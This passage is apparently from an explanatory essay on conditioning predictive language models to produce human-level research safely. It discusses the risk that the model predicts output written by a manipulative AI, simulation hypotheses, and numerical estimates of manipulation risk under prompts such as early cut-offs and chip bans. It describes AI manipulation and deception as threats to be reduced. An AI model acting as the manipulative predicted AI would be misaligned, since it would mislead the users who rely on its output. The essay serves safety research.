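The method has two weaknesses for excluding AI that these experiments don't address. First, AI systems wrote all the synthetic documents, so a predictor trained on them might learn that its camera records a lot of AI text. Having people write 40,000 documents for each condition would be very expensive. Second, a model that fully accepts a ban on AI research can still attribute the ban to a manipulative AI. Believing the records rules out a prompt or a hoax, but it doesn't change the odds of that explanation.

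### One camera or any stream that fits?

Many of these problems depend on what the model takes its camera to be. It might have learned to predict one physical process, such as whatever appears on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. Or it might consider every process that could have produced the data it has seen, and weight each by how well it fits. Hubinger and colleagues call the second kind of model a *general inductor* in the forum version of their paper. As with false labels, a general inductor may try to explain the user's prompt as a separate data stream, while the first kind, a physical predictor, can ignore where the prompt came from.

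A general inductor might also treat its data as coming from a simulation run by a future AI, which was the earlier worry. The simulators could change the simulation at will, so the model might predict an ordinary year of research followed by something they chose to insert.

Suppose the model assigns a 1% probability to somebody running 1,000 such simulations, and counts every stream that matches its data equally. The expected number of simulated streams is then ten for each real one, so the model should assign about a 91% probability to its own data coming from a simulation. Other ways of counting would give other answers. A model tied to one physical camera would assign none of this probability to simulations, because a simulated camera is a different camera.

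No footage can refute the simulation hypothesis, even with valid signatures. A truly random number generator doesn't help either, because a simulator can choose the number. A convenient draw therefore makes a simulation more likely.

The people in the predicted world might also grow suspicious. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a user who runs a company by asking a model to predict interviews with Bill Gates. It might be obvious to the predicted Gates from the questions that somebody was using his answers, and it isn't clear how he would react. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* observes that real people often discuss whether they live in a simulation without letting it affect what they do. But people in a very improbable world would have stronger reasons to act on the idea.

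A model might never represent simulations, because it doesn't need them to predict its training data well. However, if it learns a general method of searching for explanations, that search will include simulations. It might instead consider the possibility of a simulation but refuse to act on it, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail. Hubinger and colleagues think such a refusal would require something more like an agent than a predictor.

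They expect the general inductor to be the simplest kind of predictor for training to find, because it doesn't have to store a description of any particular camera. They therefore suggest collecting data as simply as possible, mainly so that an honest predictor is no harder to learn than a deceptive agent. Simple collection should also make a physical camera easier to represent. In a comment on the post, Jacob Pfau added that the more carefully developers clean a dataset, the more a model gains from understanding its own situation.

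This advice conflicts with much of what a user of footage would want. Desk cameras, signatures, discriminator reports, date labels and filters all help the user specify a world better, but they also complicate the collection process and lengthen the description of the camera that the model would have to learn.

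## What do the strategies achieve on the same task, alone and combined?

Suppose a user in October 2026 wants a report on how to detect when a language model is deceiving people, and a good human team would need five years to write it. The user could ask for it in five ways:

- train a model on text up to the end of 2021 and ask for the team's report, dated late 2026;
- show a current model records of a team that started work in 2016, and ask for its report, dated 2021;
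- ask a current model for the report, dated October 2027;
- ask a current model for a report labelled with a trusted publisher's web address and a date in 2031;
- give a current model video of a team starting work, and ask what the same camera shows in 2031.

The table shows which of the four routes each method closes to AI.

| Method | AI already running | AI built later | AI text in the records | Prediction changes the outcome | Natural probability | Worth of the output |
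|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early cut-off | Mostly closed | Partly closed | Closed for training text only | Closed if the model knows those years are past | Little changed | Up to five years' work, from a weaker model |
| Old date, current model | Closed if the model accepts the date | Weakly closed | Partly closed | Mostly closed | Much lower, since real history contradicts the records | Anything from fiction to five years' work |
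| One-year horizon | Open | Mostly closed | Open | Open | Low, unless a team is nearly finished | A report that people were about to publish |
| Label only | Open | Open | Partly closed | Open | Little changed | Up to five years' work, if the model really looks ahead |
| Footage only | Open | Open | Partly closed | Open | Lower, since few teams let anyone film them | The same, with some evidence that people wrote it |

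The one-year request could work because a team that began in 2022 could publish next year. The natural probability is roughly the chance that such a team exists, so the method suits problems that people have already studied for years. The user gains at most one year.

With the early cut-off, the user already has the real research from 2022 to 2026, so a prediction is only useful if it includes a condition that changes what happened, such as a team choosing a different method in 2022. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest choosing that condition with hindsight. By 2026 it may be clear that researchers picked one approach largely by accident and that another would have worked. The user can ask the older model what would have followed if they had picked the better one. This is still somewhat risky, because that choice may have been unlikely at the time.

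A report suits all five methods because the user can only get text from the model. If a plan's main benefit is a treaty or a new generation of trained researchers, predicting that the plan succeeds doesn't produce either one in the real world. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest asking instead for text that would carry over part of the benefit, such as a manual on how the treaty campaign succeeded or a long interview with a great researcher.

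### How good could the report be?

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "max human" for the limit on what anyone can safely ask a model to produce. A task is within the limit if some group of highly capable people could accomplish it under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. If a request exceeds the limit, the model will almost certainly predict an AI's work, as explained earlier. The report in this example is within the limit because a good team could write it in ordinary conditions.

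Requests far below the ceiling can still be useful. Researchers do much better work on their best days than on their worst, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest predicting one researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood. Such a model could help design experiments, criticise arguments and write code. One good day is common, but a single history with 250 in a row would be very unlikely, so the user should ask for each day's work separately.

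Computers passed the ceiling in chess long ago. It is harder to tell whether language models have passed it in 2026, because most tests compare a model with one person working for hours or days, and beating that person is weak evidence that the model exceeds what a large team could do in five years. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, in the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that an AI could do tasks that take people arbitrarily long. People can do every task on that scale, so no score on it can show that a system has passed the ceiling.

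A verified proof of something that many specialists had tried to prove for decades would be better evidence. Mathematics and programming are likely to be among the first fields where language models pass the ceiling, because a program can check the answers and training can reward correct ones. Once a model passes the ceiling in a field, careful conditioning can no longer safely draw out everything the model can do there, though it could still work in fields where the best human teams remain ahead.

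### Why ask for less than the best?

Hubinger and colleagues' advice to "ask for less" has a strict form and a looser one. In the strict form, the user requests only what a person would probably have produced anyway. In the looser form, the user can request anything up to the limit of human ability, as long as the model can deliver it.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that people would naturally produce the full report within five years, and a 50% chance that they would produce a simpler one. The 0.1% baseline and 2% yearly chance from the earlier horizon examples give a 9.7% probability that a manipulative AI exists by the end of the five years. Asking for the full report then carries a 68% risk of manipulation, and asking for the simpler one carries an 18% risk. If the model can only write at the simpler standard, asking for the full report produces work of about the same quality at nearly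 four times the risk.

Some training methods make it easier to request a particular level of performance. A *decision transformer*, for example, predicts its reward before it produces the output that earns it, so a user can specify a moderate reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes towards high reward, which may amount to asking for more than the model can do. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that a careless user of a decision transformer could easily specify a reward far above anything in its training data, which would be more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning.

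### Does predicting an expert produce expert work?

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why a model may perform worse than the people it predicts, even when its predictions are as good as its data allow.

One is the *auto-suggestive delusion*, an idea from earlier work. Suppose a trader buys shares only when private information shows that the price will rise. A model given the purchases and profits, but not the information, learns that a purchase leads to a profit. When it plays the trader, it has to guess whether to buy, and if it buys, it treats its own purchase as evidence that the price will rise.

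Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock of 15 switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game. The correct settings of the other five changed between games, and only the experts in the training data knew them. A small model trained on the experts' games tended to predict that the lock had opened when it hadn't. Further training on the model's own attempts, with the failures marked, cut the researchers' measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18.

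This matters for a research report, because a model that has run no experiments must invent their results. It may then build the rest of its argument on an invented result as if it had been observed. The report's data would be worthless as evidence, but its proofs and experimental designs could still be valuable, because a reader can check the proofs and try the designs.

The other problem is *predictor-policy incoherence*, in which a model chooses its next step as if a less competent agent would choose the later ones. In Douglas and colleagues' example, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Players who choose at random therefore win a quarter of the time after starting with a diamond and half the time after starting with a heart. A model trained on these players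 and conditioned on winning starts with a heart two thirds of the time. It wins two thirds of its games, but it would win all of them if it always started with a diamond, because it would then always pick diamonds for the other two steps.

A model asked for a successful project might likewise avoid a plan that needs several good decisions in a row, because most researchers who tried such a plan failed. Retraining on successful attempts helps here too. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the average score of a model playing first from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

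These were small models playing simple games, but later work found related weaknesses in language models. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) report that language models explore too little and often fail to act on what they know, and that reinforcement learning on their own reasoning reduces both problems. But this training conflicts with the aim of excluding AI, because it adds AI-written text to the model's data, which Hubinger and colleagues expect to make the model more likely to predict an AI author.

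### When is a prediction better than acting directly?

Instead of predicting a team's report, the user could hire the team. Lucassen and Hubinger compare the two choices with a short formula. Let n be the chance that the predicted world contains no manipulative AI before the user adds a condition, and c the chance that the plan succeeds if people carry it out. The user conditions on the plan having succeeded. A world without manipulation meets that condition with probability c, and a manipulated world always meets it, so the chance that the prediction is honest is

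nc / (nc + 1 − n)

If n is 0.9 and c is 0.1, this is 0.09/0.19, or about 47%, while acting directly succeeds 10% of the time. Prediction is the better choice whenever

n > 1 / (2 − c)

The break-even value of n is just over 50% for a plan that almost never works and about 91% for one that works 90% of the time. It is therefore better to carry out good plans and predict bad ones, if manipulation is fairly unlikely to begin with.

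For the five-year report, n is about 0.9 and c is 0.05. The prediction is honest 32% of the time, against a 5% chance that the real team succeeds. The formula thus favours a prediction with a 68% risk of manipulation, which shows how much depends on its assumptions:

- The real world contains no manipulative AI.
- A manipulative AI in the predicted world always meets the condition.
- A manipulated output is a total loss.
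- An honest output leads to certain success.
- If the real plan fails, that is also a total loss.

The last two assumptions favour prediction, and neither is safe. In the example with 47% and 10%, acting directly would be better if honest research helped its readers succeed less than 21% of the time, or if a failed plan left the user with more than about a 42% chance of succeeding some other way. The formula fits best when there is time for only one attempt and failure would be a disaster, but most failed research projects do little harm, and the team can try again.

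The same reasoning gives a limit for comparing a prediction with any other plan. A condition is never worth imposing if its natural probability is below

odds of a manipulative AI × odds that the other plan succeeds

When n is 0.9, the odds of a manipulative AI are 1 to 9. The limit is then about 1% if the other plan has a 10% chance of success, and 44% if it has an 80% chance. A user with a good alternative should therefore take fewer risks with predictions. Lucassen and Hubinger expect users to stop well before this limit, because coming close to it would require extraordinary confidence in the estimates.

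Users could combine the two strategies by predicting part of a plan and carrying out the rest. Suppose a plan has an easy step with a 90% chance of success and an independent hard step with a 10% chance, and n is again 0.9. Predicting both steps in one run gives about a 45% chance of success. Predicting the hard step and carrying out the easy one gives 43%. Predicting only the easy step gives 8.9%, slightly worse than the 9% from carrying out both. Under these assumptions, a single prediction of the whole plan always gives a better chance of success than a mixture, because the manipulative AI benefits from only one unlikely condition that covers everything.

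### A past date with genuine labels

An early cut-off and accurate labels address different problems, so it makes sense to combine them. The developer trains a model on text up to the end of 2021 and labels every document with its true date and web address. The user then supplies records of a team that starts work in 2022, followed by a label with a research publisher's web address and a date in late 2026.

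Suppose text from 2021 leads the model to give a 0.01% chance that a manipulative AI already exists and a 0.2% chance each year that one appears. If the full report has the same 5% natural probability as before, the cut-off alone reduces the risk of manipulation from 68% to about 17%.

The labels help the model recognise that the user wants real research. Suppose that 20% of the documents matching the request would be real without the labels and 95% would be real with them, the rest being fiction. The chance of getting honest human research would then rise from about 17% to 79%. This estimate is generous, because the model might still write a 2021 report under the later date.

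### A short horizon with an event that slows AI

A user who prefers a current model can try to make a five-year forecast safer by adding an event that delays AI. In 2022, Jermyn suggested a ban on American exports of chip designs as such an event. American companies design most machine-learning chips but factories abroad make them, so a ban would set production back by a few years while the United States built new factories. Jermyn expected the ban to arouse little suspicion because the United States has often restricted trade.

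*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimates when AI systems will be able to do software tasks that take people a month. Halving the length of task that AI can do at any given date would delay this by only 0.6 years, while doubling the time it takes for that length to double would delay it by 4.8 years. An event that slows the growth in task length for a long time should therefore help much more than one that destroys some computers once.

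Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that the length of these tasks grows in proportion to the growth in computing power. They found that under OpenAI's projection of its computing power, AI would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Their model rules out a rapid acceleration driven by software alone. METR's paper predicts that better algorithms will make up for part of any shortage of computing power, and that progress will speed up once AI does much of the research. An earlier ban is likely to be more useful.

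Suppose a ban has a 25% chance of happening naturally, would start immediately, and would cut the yearly chance of a manipulative AI appearing from 2% to 0.5% for five years. An AI that already exists could cause the ban, while one that appears later could only exploit a ban that happened naturally. The table shows the resulting risk for both reports.

| Baseline | Full report, no ban | Full report, ban | Simpler report, no ban | Simpler report, ban |
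|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 68% | 37% | 18% | 6% |
| 1% | 70% | 57% | 19% | 12% |
| 3% | 74% | 75% | 22% | 23% |

The ban helps a lot if the model assigns a very low baseline probability to a manipulative AI already existing. At a baseline of 3%, the ban does slight harm, because the increase in that probability outweighs the protection against later AIs. A war or solar flare that delayed AI as much as the ban but was less likely to occur naturally would become harmful at a lower baseline.

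### Should AI become unlikely before anything strange happens?

Jermyn also considered using a slower start to reach a very different future. His example was a religion that values only the products of human work and draws people away from AI towards things like space exploration. Such a change would be unusual enough to suggest a hidden AI, so he advised making AI extremely unlikely before asking for the change.

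This cannot be advice about the order of documents in a prompt, because by Bayes' rule, learning about a chip ban and then a religion leads to the same conclusion as learning about them in reverse, as long as the dates are the same. Real models depart somewhat from this rule. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) tested models on sequences of digits whose order carried no information. After 256 digits, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the next digit roughly 1 to 3% less probability than an exact Bayesian predictor would, and order effects could account for at most that gap.

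If moving a document changes the probability the model assigns to a hidden AI, that change is an error and does not make the user safer. Chlon and colleagues prove that averaging predictions over several document orders does at least as well as using one random order. The result applies only when the order carries no meaning, which should be true of news reports that each state their date.

The order of events in the predicted world does affect the risk. Suppose a long slowdown has a natural probability of 20% and cuts the yearly chance of a manipulative AI from 2% to 0.1%. The religious change takes twenty years and has a natural probability of 5% in either case. With a baseline of 0.1%, the risk is about 34% if the slowdown comes at the start. If the slowdown comes only after the religious change, the risk is about 98%, although the two events are no less likely to occur naturally. A manipulative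 AI then has twenty years to appear at the 2% yearly rate, and once it exists it can cause both events.

Jermyn's advice is therefore right about AI that appears later, but it doesn't protect against AI that exists at the start, which could cause both events in either order. If the baseline were 1%, the risk with the slowdown first would be about 59%. The slowdown's natural probability also has to stay well above the floor described earlier.

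Jermyn suggested looking for a likely path by starting with mild conditions and exploring perhaps one month at a time. But if the user guides each month with a condition that has a 95% natural probability, the whole path has a natural probability of about 0.2% after ten years. That alone would raise a 0.1% baseline to about 32%.

If the user imposes no conditions, an exact Bayesian predictor's estimates don't change on average when it writes another month of history and reads it back. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models violate it on several simple tasks. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes the result as a model systematically changing its own predictions by adding generated data to its prompt. Over 120 monthly steps, this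 drift could make a hidden AI seem more or less likely even though the user had added no evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* proposes a way to stabilise these predictions, which a user would probably need before exploring a long history in small steps.
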